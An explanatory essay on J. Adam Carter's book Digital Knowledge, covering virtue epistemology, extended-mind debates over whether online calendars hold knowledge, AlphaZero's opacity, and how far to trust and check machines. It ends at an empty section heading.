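# J. Adam Carter's Digital Knowledge: A Philosophical Investigation

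## What the book asks, the theory behind it and how it was received

*Digital Knowledge* (2024) is a book by the philosopher J. Adam Carter about digital knowledge, which is roughly knowledge whose storage or production depends on digital technology. It belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and how people come to have it. Many people now keep their appointments in an online calendar instead of remembering them, and a growing share of new discoveries comes from machine learning, in which computers find patterns in large amounts of data. Carter asks when information stored or produced in these ways counts as knowledge and what can undermine that knowledge.

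Carter is Professor of Philosophy at the University of Glasgow, where he co-directs the COGITO Epistemology Research Centre. According to his profile at Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, he also leads the research project "Digital Knowledge: A New Framework for Digital Epistemic Virtues", which has about £980,000 in funding for 2022 to 2026. Routledge published the 198-page book in its series Routledge Studies in Epistemology, in hardback on 31 January 2024 and in paperback on 27 May 2025.

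### Four questions and six chapters

Routledge bills the book as the first rigorous study of its subject and lists four questions that Carter examines in it. In paraphrase:

1. How does mere digital information become reliable digital knowledge?
2. How well does digital knowledge stand up to sceptical challenges, and are there special ways in which people can lose it?
3. How should people decide which tasks to hand over entirely to intelligent machines, and when should they hand over the checking of the results as well?
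4. Could the growth of the datasphere, the total of digital data that people and machines create, copy and store, make knowledge harder to come by? If so, what would protect against that?

The six chapters run in roughly the same order. In chapter 1, Carter argues for treating digital epistemology as its own research programme. Chapter 2 covers the step from digital information to digital knowledge, and chapter 3, "The Nature of Digital Knowledge: A Bi-Level Account", covers what digital knowledge consists in. Chapter 4 is about scepticism and defeat, the "dark side" of the subject. Chapter 5 is on machine learning, the natural place for the question about handing tasks to machines, and chapter 6 is on big data, which fits the worry about the datasphere. Carter's examples include the chess program AlphaZero and the personalisation of what people see on their phones.

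Carter defends a theory of knowledge with more than one level in *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* (2023), a short book that Cambridge University Press put online seven weeks before the hardback of *Digital Knowledge* appeared. There he builds on the American philosopher Ernest Sosa, who distinguishes two levels of knowledge. Given the timing and the shared vocabulary, the phrase "bi-level account" in the chapter title very probably refers to Sosa's levels. The theory starts from a problem about luck.

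### Lucky true beliefs and the archer

A person can believe something true, and have good reason to believe it, without knowing it. *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* uses a variation on a case by Roderick Chisholm, in which a farmer called Roddy sees what looks just like a sheep in a nearby field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is actually looking at a big hairy dog, but there is a sheep behind it, out of his view. His belief is true, and he has the sort of reason people normally have for such beliefs, but he does not know that there is a sheep in the field. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used two of them in 1963 to argue against the view that knowledge is simply justified true belief.

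Virtue epistemologists hold that knowledge is true belief reached through the knower's own ability. Sosa explains the idea with an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows the archer's skill. It is apt if it hits the target because of that skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. For example, an expert shoots a well-aimed arrow, a gust blows it off course, and another gust blows it back, so it hits the target by luck.

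Sosa treats beliefs as attempts of the same kind, with truth as the target. A belief is apt if it is true because the believer formed it competently. Roddy used good eyesight in forming his belief, but the belief is accurate because a sheep he never saw happened to be standing in the right place, not because of his eyesight. His belief is therefore not apt, and if knowledge is apt belief, he lacks knowledge.

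Sosa and John Greco disagree about what it means for a belief to be true because of the believer's ability. In *Achieving Knowledge* (2010), Greco held that a belief counts as knowledge when the believer's ability is the most salient part of the causal explanation of why the belief is true. Sosa asks instead whether the belief's truth manifests the believer's competence, roughly as a glass that shatters when dropped manifests its fragility. Carter tests rival theories on cases and keeps a running scoreboard. He judges that Greco's version does well and Sosa's does better.

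The difference matters when a true belief depends more on another person or thing than on the believer's own ability. In 2007 Jennifer Lackey gave the example of a traveller who arrives in Chicago and asks a passer-by for directions to a famous building. She argued that the traveller comes to know the way, although the passer-by's knowledge explains the true belief far better than any ability of the traveller's. If she is right, a theory that grants knowledge only to people whose own ability stands out in the explanation of their true belief will deny it to people who plainly have it. Greco replied that credit can be shared, as when a footballer who scores from a brilliant pass still deserves credit for the goal. A reader who gets an answer from a phone is in much the same position as the traveller, and any virtue theory of digital knowledge faces the hard question of how little the reader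 can contribute and still deserve credit.

One could leave out ability and define knowledge as true belief that could not easily have been false. Philosophers call such a belief safe. This theory gives the right verdict on Roddy, whose belief is unsafe because he could easily have looked at the same dog with no sheep behind it. It fails on a case by Duncan Pritchard, in which a man called Temp reads the temperature of a room off a broken thermometer. The readings fluctuate at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating every time Temp looks, so that the room matches the reading. Temp's belief is safe, but he does not seem to know the temperature, because his belief is true thanks to the helper and not his own abilities.

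Pritchard's own proposal combines the two ideas. He holds that a person knows something if their belief is safe and its truth is to a significant degree attributable to their ability. This gives the right answer for both Roddy and Temp, and it requires less of the knower than Greco's account does. Carter objects that it does not explain why knowledge is more valuable than mere true belief. Plato observed in the *Meno* that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does. The reliability of a belief's source does not explain the difference in value, since a cup of espresso from a reliable machine is no better than an identical cup from an unreliable one. Carter answers that knowledge is an achievement, and that people value success through skill for its own sake, as they prefer a skilful hit in archery to a lucky one. Pritchard cannot give this answer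 because a belief can meet his weaker condition without being an achievement. The argument will persuade only those who agree that every achievement has some value of its own, even if its aim is trivial or wicked. Carter allows that such an achievement may be worth little, or be bad, all things considered.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

The idea of apt belief explains many cases of knowledge, but some cases are difficult for it. In a much-discussed example, a driver passes through a district full of fake barns, which are just fronts that look like barns from the road, and happens to look at the only real one. The driver's eyes work properly and the object is a barn, so the belief that it is a barn seems apt. But many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, because a glance at almost any of the others nearby would have produced a false belief.

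Sosa replies by distinguishing animal knowledge, which is apt belief, from reflective knowledge, which also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. The driver has animal knowledge of the barn but lacks reflective knowledge, because the driver can't tell whether eyesight is a good guide to barns on that stretch of road. Carter describes the contrast roughly as one between knowing and knowing that you know.

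The archer also illustrates the higher level when she goes hunting and has to choose her shots. She may hit a distant animal in poor light through skill, even though it was foolish to try. She performs better if she correctly judges that the shot is within her ability and shoots because of that judgement. Sosa calls such a performance fully apt. A fully apt judgement is the highest grade of knowledge in his system. It requires the two levels to be connected, so that the knower's sense of her own competence guides her conclusion and doesn't merely accompany it.

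Few epistemologists have adopted the distinction. Hilary Kornblith, its most persistent critic, argues that reflection is just another psychological process, which may be reliable or unreliable, so adding it to a belief does not by itself produce a better kind of knowledge. People who examine their own opinions often just become more confident in them. The objection is a good one against praise of reflection in general, but it is weaker against Sosa's requirement, because the second-level belief must also be apt and a merely flattering self-assessment would not qualify. Carter and Robin McKenna defended Sosa against Kornblith, with qualifications, in a 2019 article.

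In *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* Carter keeps the two levels but changes the account of them and of how they relate. He divides reflective knowledge into descriptive and predictive kinds. The names seem to distinguish assessing a belief one already holds from forecasting how well one would do if one made up one's mind, as the hunter does before she shoots. He also holds that beliefs come in strata, because some aim higher than others. For example, a quiz contestant who guesses wants only to be right, whereas a doctor making a diagnosis is trying to be right through competence, and fails by her own standard if she is right by chance.

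Carter's remaining changes concern fully apt judgement. He gives a new account of how the higher level must support the lower, and of which risks a careful knower may leave unexamined. A fielder catching a ball under floodlights assumes that the lights will stay on, and he is not negligent in doing so even though lights sometimes fail. Carter's theory is meant to identify which background assumptions people can make without negligence. People who rely on digital devices make many background assumptions about software and servers they have never examined, so this part of the theory is directly relevant to his other book.

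### Defeaters

A person can lose good grounds for a belief by learning something new, which epistemologists call a defeater. Since the work of John Pollock, they have distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater counts directly against the belief, while an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the belief's source without being evidence for or against its truth.

Suppose that this time Roddy is looking at a real sheep in plain view. A neighbour tells him that the owner sold the whole flock this morning and the field is empty. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think there is no sheep. If the neighbour says instead that someone nearby keeps large woolly dogs that look just like sheep from the road, Roddy has an undercutting defeater. There may still be a sheep in the field, but what he sees is no longer enough to show that there is. In both cases he should give up his belief, or at least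 suspend it until he has taken a closer look. Further information can also cancel a defeater, as when Roddy learns that the neighbour was joking.

A defeater does not have to be true. Roddy would be unreasonable to ignore the neighbour even if the flock is still there and the dogs do not exist. This creates a difficulty for anyone who identifies knowledge with apt belief. If Roddy keeps trusting his eyes, and they are in fact working well on a real sheep, his belief still seems to be true because of his competence. A virtue epistemologist who recognises only one level of knowledge has to say either that he still knows, which sounds odd, or that ignoring the warning somehow undermines his competence. Recognising two levels allows a more natural answer, which is that Roddy keeps his animal knowledge but loses the reflective kind because he can no longer competently regard his eyesight as a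 good guide.

Defeat differs from the sceptic's challenge, which Carter takes up in the same chapter of *Digital Knowledge*. A sceptic argues that people know little or nothing because they could be mistaken, for example because they could be dreaming. Defeat involves a specific reason to doubt a specific belief, like the one Roddy's neighbour gives him. A user who learns that an app has been showing wrong times since its last update would also have such a reason, and does not need a general theory of scepticism to see that they should look elsewhere.

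### Reception

As of December 2026, no review of *Digital Knowledge* or symposium on it appears to be in print. Critics have paid more attention to Carter's *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), in which he argues that a belief can be knowledge only if it is the believer's own and not forced on them by a device. Tweedt reviewed that book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, and Carter's reply to five commentaries on it came out in the journal *Inquiry* in 2026.

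Some philosophers close to Carter have also written about the subject of *Digital Knowledge*. Jesper Kallestrup, who has written with Carter, published *Digitally extended knowledge* in the journal *Synthese* in 2024. The article discusses digital knowledge and the idea that devices can form part of a person's mind. Kallestrup thanks Carter for comments, and a research grant that supported the article also supported *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*.

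## When information in an online calendar counts as knowledge

Routledge introduces Carter's book by asking whether you would know where to be next week, and when, if your online calendar went down. Many people would say no. Perhaps they never knew their appointments and only knew where to look them up. Or perhaps they did know them and lost that knowledge when the service failed, as people can lose knowledge through a head injury. The right explanation depends on whether part of what a person knows can be stored outside their body.

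A calendar entry is not knowledge by itself, since a server can hold a true record of something that nobody is aware of. Someone has to believe the information, and the belief has to be true because of ability, not luck. When the owner reads the entry, she forms a belief, as she would with a paper diary. People also know many things they are not thinking about, such as the name of their first school. Philosophers call these dispositional beliefs, which a person has because the information is there for her to draw on. It is harder to say whether a closed calendar can hold such a belief for its owner.

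### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that information in a notebook can be among a person's beliefs. They imagine Otto, who has severe memory loss and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook and sets off for 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and does the same. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They rely on a "parity principle", which says that if part of the world does a job that people would readily count as thinking or remembering if it happened in the head, then it is part of the person's thinking or remembering.

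This is the thesis of extended cognition. Without limits it would be absurd, and Clark concedes that he would not know all the facts in an encyclopaedia just because he had paid for it and kept it in his garage. He and Chalmers therefore set conditions for counting a notebook or device as part of someone's memory:

1. It is reliably available, and the person regularly uses it.
2. She accepts what she finds in it more or less automatically, as she would accept something she remembered.
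3. She can get at the information easily when she needs it.
4. The information is there because she endorsed it at some time in the past.

Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, uses the first three conditions, while Tanesini (2022), in *Scaffolding Knowledge*, also includes past endorsement. The difference matters for entries that software creates without the owner's involvement.

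Smart also points out that the information in Otto's notebook goes wherever the notebook goes, whereas a phone can be in its owner's hand while her online calendar is out of reach. Access to the information therefore matters, rather than possession of the device. He concludes that a disconnected phone can no longer support extended beliefs. If he is right, the owner loses some of her beliefs during an outage, unless the phone keeps its own copy of the calendar.

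### Carter's case against keeping knowledge in the head

In a 2022 article, Carter argues that epistemologists tend to assume, without much argument, that all knowledge is in the head. He traces this assumption to the claims that knowledge requires belief and that beliefs seem to be states of the brain. He accepts the first claim, but thinks knowledge requires only dispositional belief, and he denies that a dispositional belief has to be in the brain.

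Carter tests the link between knowledge and belief on Colin Radford's 1966 case of Kate, who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", thinking she is guessing. Many people think that she knows the answer although she does not believe it. Carter replies that she lacks only a conscious belief, because the date is still in her memory and still guides what she writes. If it did not, her right answer would be pure luck, and there would be no reason to say that she knew it. Keeping information available for later use does not require a brain, although conscious belief plausibly does.

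Carter's treatment of Kate also suggests that the calendar's owner would lack knowledge of an entry during an outage. The entry may still exist on a server, but it does nothing to guide her, so by the standard he applies to Kate, she would lack the belief that knowledge requires, at least until the service returns. She could still have known where to be next week before the calendar went down.

Katalin Farkas instead holds that Otto knows the address but does not believe it. She follows Edward Craig, who held that people have the concept of knowledge because they need to pick out reliable informants. People asked whether they know a friend's phone number say "sure" and reach for their phones. Carter answers that Otto is a reliable informant because he keeps correct information where he can readily find and endorse it, and that this is very much like having a dispositional belief. Once Farkas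 allows that knowledge can be outside the head, she has no principled reason to deny that belief can be too. This argument works against Farkas, but not against someone who thinks Otto has neither the knowledge nor the belief.

Carter answers that opponent with a historical argument. Other doctrines that philosophers inherited from Descartes about what is internal to the mind have lost support. For example, only 246 of 931 philosophers in a survey published in 2014 held that justification depends entirely on factors internal to the believer. Cognitive scientists increasingly hold that the body takes part in thinking. A baseball outfielder, for instance, solves the hard problem of catching a fly ball partly by moving, running so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. Carter adds that in 2019 researchers gave mice artificial memories that guided their behaviour just as natural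 ones do, which is evidence against the idea that memory must be wholly biological in origin.

The evidence is uneven and does not show that a phone can hold a belief. Philosophers' opinions are a weak guide to where the mind stops, the outfielder is still using his own body, and the artificial memories were in the brains of the mice. But Carter concludes only that epistemologists can ask whether digitally stored information is literally knowledge without giving up anything their other work requires.

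### Two levels and a dentist's appointment

The title of chapter 3 of *Digital Knowledge* includes the phrase "bi-level account". Carter had already used the phrase in the title of a 2020 article, "On behalf of a bi-level account of trust", which is listed on the University of Glasgow's *Professor J Adam Carter* page. He titled the first two chapters of *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* "One Level Is Good" and "Two Levels Is Even Better".

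These works suggest reconstructing the account's two levels as Sosa's animal and reflective knowledge. Information in a calendar is animal knowledge if the calendar's owner believes it and her belief is true because of her competence, including her competence in using the calendar. It is reflective knowledge if she also has a competent view of how far she can rely on the calendar.

In an invented example, Nadia has a dentist's appointment at three on Tuesday. She typed it into her calendar a month ago, uses the calendar every day and has always found it accurate. It is now Saturday, her phone is in her bag, and she cannot remember the time of the appointment. On the view that all knowledge is in the head, she does not know the time, though she could find it out in seconds. If extended cognition is right, she has a dispositional belief about it, because the calendar meets all four conditions.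 The belief is true because she entered the right time and chose a reliable place to keep it, so she has animal knowledge. She probably has reflective knowledge too, since years of turning up at the right time have given her good reason to rely on the calendar.

Now suppose that a syncing fault moves the entry to four o'clock. By coincidence, the receptionist has also moved the appointment to four, but the message telling Nadia never reached her. The entry is correct only by luck, so Nadia does not know when her appointment is, even while she is looking at the screen. People who disagree about Otto can agree about this, because the problem does not depend on where the information is stored.

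Suppose instead that the fault scrambles most of Nadia's entries but happens to leave her dentist appointment intact. The entry is still correct because she typed it correctly and the software preserved it, so her belief looks apt. But the fault could easily have changed this entry too, and she would not have noticed. She is like the driver who looks at the only real barn among the fakes. On Sosa's approach, she would have animal knowledge of the appointment but not reflective knowledge. Philosophers who think knowledge must be safe would deny that she knows about the appointment at all.

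Finally, suppose that Nadia never typed anything. She asked the dentist for any free time next week, the receptionist emailed her a confirmation, and her calendar software added the appointment automatically. The entry is correct and the software is reliable, but she hasn't seen the email or the entry. If the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions were enough, she would already believe that her appointment is at three on Tuesday, although she has never had that thought. The requirement of past endorsement rules this out. A virtue epistemologist has a further reason to deny that she knows the time, because she has contributed almost nothing to the truth of the supposed belief. She only switched on a useful feature, whereas the traveller in Chicago at least chooses someone to ask for directions. Once she reads the calendar entry, she can know the time in the ordinary way.

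### Trusting a device and checking it

Reflective knowledge seems to require some attention to how reliable the calendar is, but Clark and Chalmers's conditions require the owner to trust it without much scrutiny. Clark (2015), in *What "extended me" knows*, presents this as a dilemma in which a device seems less like something a person could use with skill and care the more it seems like part of her mind. People inspect tools, but they do not normally inspect their own memory before using it.

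Clark answers that a person's brain can do much of the checking unconsciously. He appeals to the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and responds to its errors. Nadia might never think about whether her calendar works, but still be startled if it shows a dentist's appointment at three in the morning. Unconscious checking could support reflective knowledge only if the higher level does not have to be conscious. Smart and Clowes describe a similar conflict between trusting information on the internet automatically and scrutinising it. They report that Schwengerer resolves it by changing the theory of the extended mind, so that trust is one of several dimensions on which a resource can be more or less integrated with a person's thinking.

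Carter himself has doubted that Otto knows the museum's address. In Tanesini's account of "Extended Circularity", Carter's chapter with Kallestrup in *Extended Epistemology*, Otto lacks this knowledge because he has no independent way to check whether his notebook is reliable. She replies that most users of technology can check their devices from time to time because they use them to add to a normal memory, whereas Otto's notebook makes up for an impairment. Nadia can compare her calendar with what she remembers of last week, or phone the dentist.

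### The risk of knowing too much

If a calendar can hold its owner's knowledge, the rest of her phone may too, including thousands of messages, a dictionary and an old washing machine manual. Philosophers call this problem "cognitive bloat". *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge* (2014) gives a simple argument for taking it seriously. Belief seems to be the part of knowledge most firmly inside the person. Truth is already outside her, and on many theories so is at least part of her justification. So if belief can extend into a device, there is little reason to think knowledge cannot.

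Requiring that a person once endorsed the information would exclude the unread manual. But people also absorb things without noticing, such as the colour of a neighbour's front door, and we still call these beliefs even though the person never endorsed them. If beliefs in the head don't need endorsement, the parity principle makes it hard to require it for information stored outside the head.

A virtue epistemologist can use the idea that knowledge is an achievement to look for the limit. Kallestrup notes in his 2024 article that this idea makes bloat a special problem for extended knowledge, because a theory that counts too many things as achievements must be wrong somewhere. He explores the proposal that a software system, rather than a particular device, extends a person's knowledge, and asks whether this would expand knowledge too far. The proposal suits calendars, since Nadia can open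 the same one on a phone, a laptop or a watch. It also means that she would not get credit for everything on her phone merely because she relies on the phone. She would have to use each program in the right way, and even a program she uses well could contain entries that are not to her credit, such as the appointment she has never seen.

### Supports for thinking

Tanesini thinks most information tools are scaffolds rather than parts of the mind. A scaffold is something in a person's surroundings that makes a mental task easier. A bartender who lines up glasses of different shapes, for example, does not have to remember the order of the drinks, because he can see it. Tanesini argues that notebooks and shopping lists similarly replace a memory task with a perceptual one rather than extending memory. On this view, Nadia does not yet know the time of her appointment on Saturday, but she has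 arranged things so that she will know it as soon as she looks.

Tanesini mainly argues that notebooks are useful because they are unlike memory. Human memory blends separate events, changes under other people's influence and reshapes the past to suit present interests, whereas a written note stays as it was. She also observes that most tools have a standard design to suit many users, so they rarely become closely integrated with any one person's thinking. Mobile phones are the clearest exception she allows, because owners choose and arrange what is on them.

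Supporters of extended cognition can reply that they never claimed a close resemblance. Clark requires only that the notebook play roughly the same role as memory, by making information available to guide what Otto thinks and does. The main dispute is over how closely the roles must match. Calendars differ from memory in one way that is hard to dismiss. If Nadia hears that the dentist's surgery will be closed on Tuesday, she will normally change her mind about the appointment at once, but the calendar entry will stay the same until someone edits it. If the entry is part of her belief, she seems for a while to believe both that the appointment is on and that it is off. Treating the calendar as scaffolding avoids this result, but it denies knowledge to people who would say without hesitation that they know when their appointments are.

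### Whether the belief is her own

In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), Carter argues that knowledge also depends on how a person came to hold a belief. He begins with Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, who doesn't know that a device in his head gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Most epistemologists deny that he knows the temperature, many because they think his belief lacks justification. As Tweedt explains, Carter changes the case so that the device also makes Truetemp believe good reasons for his temperature beliefs, or rewires the rest of his mind to fit them. Carter holds that Truetemp still lacks knowledge, even if he agreed to the implant. He also compares two women with identical psychologies who believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe, Ann because she read it in a book and Beth because scientists brainwashed her, and holds that only Ann knows it.

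Carter's explanation is that Beth's belief is not autonomous. A belief is not autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences and, as a result, she cannot easily give it up. Carter claims that a belief can meet every other epistemic condition on knowledge without being autonomous, and vice versa. Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, identifies this independence as the book's bold new idea.

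Pritchard denies that knowledge needs a separate autonomy condition. If knowledge must come from a person's own cognitive agency, as virtue epistemologists hold, a belief that a device simply puts into someone's head already fails to qualify. He adds that the states in Carter's examples are beliefs only in a loose sense of the word. Knowledge requires belief in a narrower sense, so any theory of knowledge could exclude these examples without mentioning autonomy.

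The appointment that Nadia has never seen gives Pritchard's objection some support. The software added it without any use of her competences, so it meets the first part of Carter's test for a belief that is not autonomous. But it does not meet the second part, because she could easily drop the belief, if she has one, on learning that the appointment was cancelled. She fails to know the time because she lacks the ability and does not really believe it, and the autonomy condition does not explain this failure. Tweedt recommends that Carter remove the second part of the test, since a rewired Truetemp could also respond to counterevidence. The unseen entry would then fail the autonomy condition, but virtue epistemology already implies, without that condition, that Nadia does not know the time.

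Carter published a reply to his critics in 2026. His wording of the condition would let him answer that only the way a person acquires a belief matters, so an imposed belief can never become autonomous. Pritchard anticipates this answer and rejects it, because he thinks an implanted belief becomes the person's own once she has integrated it with the rest of what she thinks. Carter's remarks on skills in the same book make the answer harder for him to give. According to Tweedt, Carter allows that someone with a recent implant may lack genuine know-how but can gain it over time by learning how the device performs and when it misfires. Tweedt objects that this makes autonomy look like a matter of skill. People also come to rely sensibly on a calendar this way, by using it long enough to notice when something is wrong.

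## AlphaZero's chess and how far to trust and check a machine

Machine learning can produce results that nobody had before, unlike a calendar, which returns what someone entered. A user may therefore have nothing to compare those results with. One of Carter's examples is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

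### Two ways of choosing a move

Both programs chose moves by exploring possible continuations and evaluating the positions they led to. At the time of the match, Stockfish evaluated positions with a human-written formula that added up points for features such as the remaining pieces, their freedom to move, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish stopped exploring a line of play once it found a reply that made the line worse than an alternative it had already examined. It searched about 60 million positions a second.

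AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second. Instead of a hand-written formula, it used a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For any position, the network gave each legal move a probability, indicating how promising it was, and estimated the game's result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The program then explored one line of moves after another, favouring moves that had done well so far, moves the network rated as promising and moves it had rarely tried. Each time it reached a new position, it included the network's estimate in a running average for every move that led there. After many rounds, it played the move it had explored most.

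DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. The network's weights started as random numbers, so its first games were close to random. During 44 million games against itself, a training algorithm adjusted the weights to bring its estimates of the results closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the choices made after searching. Searching usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network could keep improving by imitating the search. Training took nine hours on thousands of specialised processors, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four.

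DeepMind announced the first result in December 2017. In 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected that the fixed time stopped Stockfish from thinking longer in critical positions, and that it had too little memory and no library of prepared openings. A year later, DeepMind published the results of a longer match in *Science*, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move and better hardware for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020, and later versions are far stronger than the one AlphaZero beat.

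### Why AlphaZero is harder to follow

Philosophers call a process opaque to someone who does not know everything relevant to how it works. Often the person can learn the rest. Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) uses Paul Humphreys's term "essential" opacity for cases where human limitations prevent this. Even the old Stockfish was essentially opaque by that standard, because nobody can follow 60 million positions a second.

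AlphaZero searched a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but its evaluations were much harder to explain. A programmer could see how many points Stockfish gave for the king's safety in any position. AlphaZero's estimate came from millions of weights that nobody had chosen individually and that had no labels in chess terms.

Researchers can still learn something about what the network computes. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether simple formulas could recover human chess concepts from its internal activity. The formulas recovered many concepts, often more accurately than from the raw board position, which suggests that the network had computed relevant information. Its estimates mainly followed material early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. But the recovery was usually incomplete,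 and the method finds only correlations, so it does not show that the network uses a concept when it rates a move. A player who follows AlphaZero's advice therefore has excellent evidence that a move is good, but often little idea why.

### Which tasks to hand over

Chapter 5 of *Digital Knowledge* is about machine learning. Carter asks in the book which tasks to outsource entirely to machines and when to outsource the checking too, and AlphaZero's match bears on both questions. In *Autonomy, Cognitive Offloading, and Education* (2018), he had already asked how much outsourcing is too much.

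Carter returned to the first question in *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023), a post on a Cardiff University blog. It starts with Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov later wrote that intelligent machines would take over the menial parts of thinking and leave people free for creativity and joy. Carter found this idea attractive in 2017. By 2023, ChatGPT could write a short philosophical critique that he would have graded at about a B, and he no longer expected the tasks worth doing to remain separate from those machines can do.

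Carter concludes that an activity does not become pointless for people just because a machine can do it. Chess supports this conclusion, since people still enjoy playing even though a phone can beat the world's best player. Someone preparing for a tournament has good reason to let an engine find the best reply to an opening, but letting it choose her moves during the game would defeat the purpose of playing. Carter says people need "delegative skills" to hand tasks over reliably and in a way that fits a good human life. These skills include recognising what not to delegate even when a machine could do it.

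Carter emphasises, according to Levy's *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, that the more people depend on a tool for a task, the less they develop their own ability to do it. Carter discusses a thought experiment by Michael Lynch in which a society relies heavily on networked information and the network suddenly fails. Levy first suggests that people should preserve general-purpose abilities and can safely outsource specialised ones, such as reading Sanskrit. He then doubts that this would help much in a real collapse, since people have always depended on knowledge that others built up. For example, the explorers of the Franklin expedition starved in a region the local Netsilik people considered rich in food. Levy thinks it would be wiser to build backups into the networks, though he allows that some abilities may matter for autonomy even if nobody needs them to survive.

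Some philosophers recommend that a person treat a machine's answer as one reason among others and keep using her own judgement. This compromise would preserve her skills and her ability to oversee the machine, but it could also make her decisions worse. For example, a chess player who sometimes overrules a much stronger engine will usually do so when the engine is right.

### Checking the machine and the checker

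It can make sense to outsource a task and still check the result yourself. If an engine finds a forced checkmate in three moves, a patient player can confirm it by going through every possible defence. A sacrifice that brings an advantage thirty moves later is much harder to check. Winning the game would not show that the sacrifice was the best move. A second engine might not settle the question either, because if Stockfish had rejected one of AlphaZero's moves in 2017, Stockfish could easily have been wrong.

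An invented example shows what a second machine can add. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A checker passes all the right answers and catches 80% of the 50 errors, so 10 errors get through. Of the 960 answers that pass, 950 are right, or about 99%. Now suppose the checker has many of the same blind spots as the machine and catches only 20% of the errors. Then 40 get through, and only 950 of the 990 passed answers are right, or about 96%. That is hardly better than the 95% the user would have had without a checker. In general, if the machine is right with probability *r* and the checker catches a share *c* of its errors, the probability that a passed answer is right is

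*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)).

The worse checker may also seem more reassuring, because it approves 99% of the answers, while the better one approves 96%. To tell which is better, the user needs some questions whose answers she knows from another source. A third machine that catches 80% of the 10 errors the better checker missed would leave only 2, but one that misses the same errors would leave all 10.

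This threatens a regress. The user needs a reason to rely on the checker, and if another machine provides that reason, she needs a reason to rely on that machine too. The chain could go on forever or form a circle, as when two programs approve each other's work. If it stops somewhere, the user needs to be entitled to stop there.

Checking is safest when it ends with something people can verify by their own ability, like the checkmate in three. It can also end with a good track record. Koskinen describes a proposal by Durán and Formanek that scientists may rely on opaque computer simulations if they have reliable grounds for thinking the results are reliable, such as validation tests, past successes and expert knowledge. Scientists would then assess methods people understand instead of what happens inside the machine. But a good record may not carry over to unfamiliar cases. Koskinen cites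 researchers who designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers classify almost any scene containing it as a toaster. A long record on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness.

Carter's theory of knowledge also suggests that a user may take some things for granted without negligence, just as a fielder may assume that the floodlights will stay on. She needn't investigate the electricity supply before trusting a checker. Ignoring shared blind spots would be harder to excuse, since they are a foreseeable way for two similar machines to fail together. Someone who ignores them might still have animal knowledge of a correct answer, but she would lack the competent view of its reliability that reflective knowledge requires.

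### Trust as a performance

Carter applies the same ideas to trust in the article "Trust as performance" (2022) and the book *A Telic Theory of Trust* (2024). He treats trusting as an attempt with an aim, like the archer's shot. The attempt succeeds if the trusted party does what the truster relies on it to do, and it is apt if it succeeds because of the truster's competence in trusting. Someone who lends money to a random stranger and gets it back has trusted successfully, but only by luck. In his 2020 article on trust, Carter adds a higher level called "convictive" trust, which roughly requires a competent view of whether trusting will succeed. On this view, two players can accept the same excellent move from AlphaZero, but the one who knows how the program has performed in similar positions trusts better than the one who believes whatever appears on the screen.

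Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion hold that for an AI system, as for anything else, to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and that a thing's function can give it obligations even if it has no mind. A heart ought to pump blood, and a system for diagnosing cancer ought to identify tumours correctly. Carter raised a dilemma for this account in 2023. If every function creates obligations relevant to trust, then YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching, could be fully trustworthy while spreading conspiracy theories. If only the function of representing the world accurately creates such obligations, the account cannot classify a useful coding system such as AlphaCode as trustworthy, because AlphaCode's function is to write code that works.

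Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* by accepting all functions and saying that trustworthiness is always relative to a task. The recommender can be trustworthy at keeping people watching without being trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, just as a gang member can be trustworthy as a gang member. This avoids the contradiction, but the user must still find out whether the machine's function matches her purpose. AlphaZero may be trustworthy at winning games and still be a poor guide for a beginner, who might do better with a simpler move she can follow up.

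Deferral means accepting someone else's answer because they are better placed to find it. The University of Glasgow lists an article by Carter and Kallestrup on the subject, "Virtuous deferral" (*Noûs*, 2026). "Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics" (Kallestrup and Cavasin, 2025) uses Sosa's theory to explain what makes deferral good. In that theory, a complete competence requires skill, good condition and a suitable situation. Someone who is good at choosing experts could therefore still defer badly when exhausted, or in a place full of convincing impostors. Kallestrup and Cavasin see no real conflict between thinking for oneself and deferring to authorities for knowledge one cannot get alone.

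### Trust between scientists

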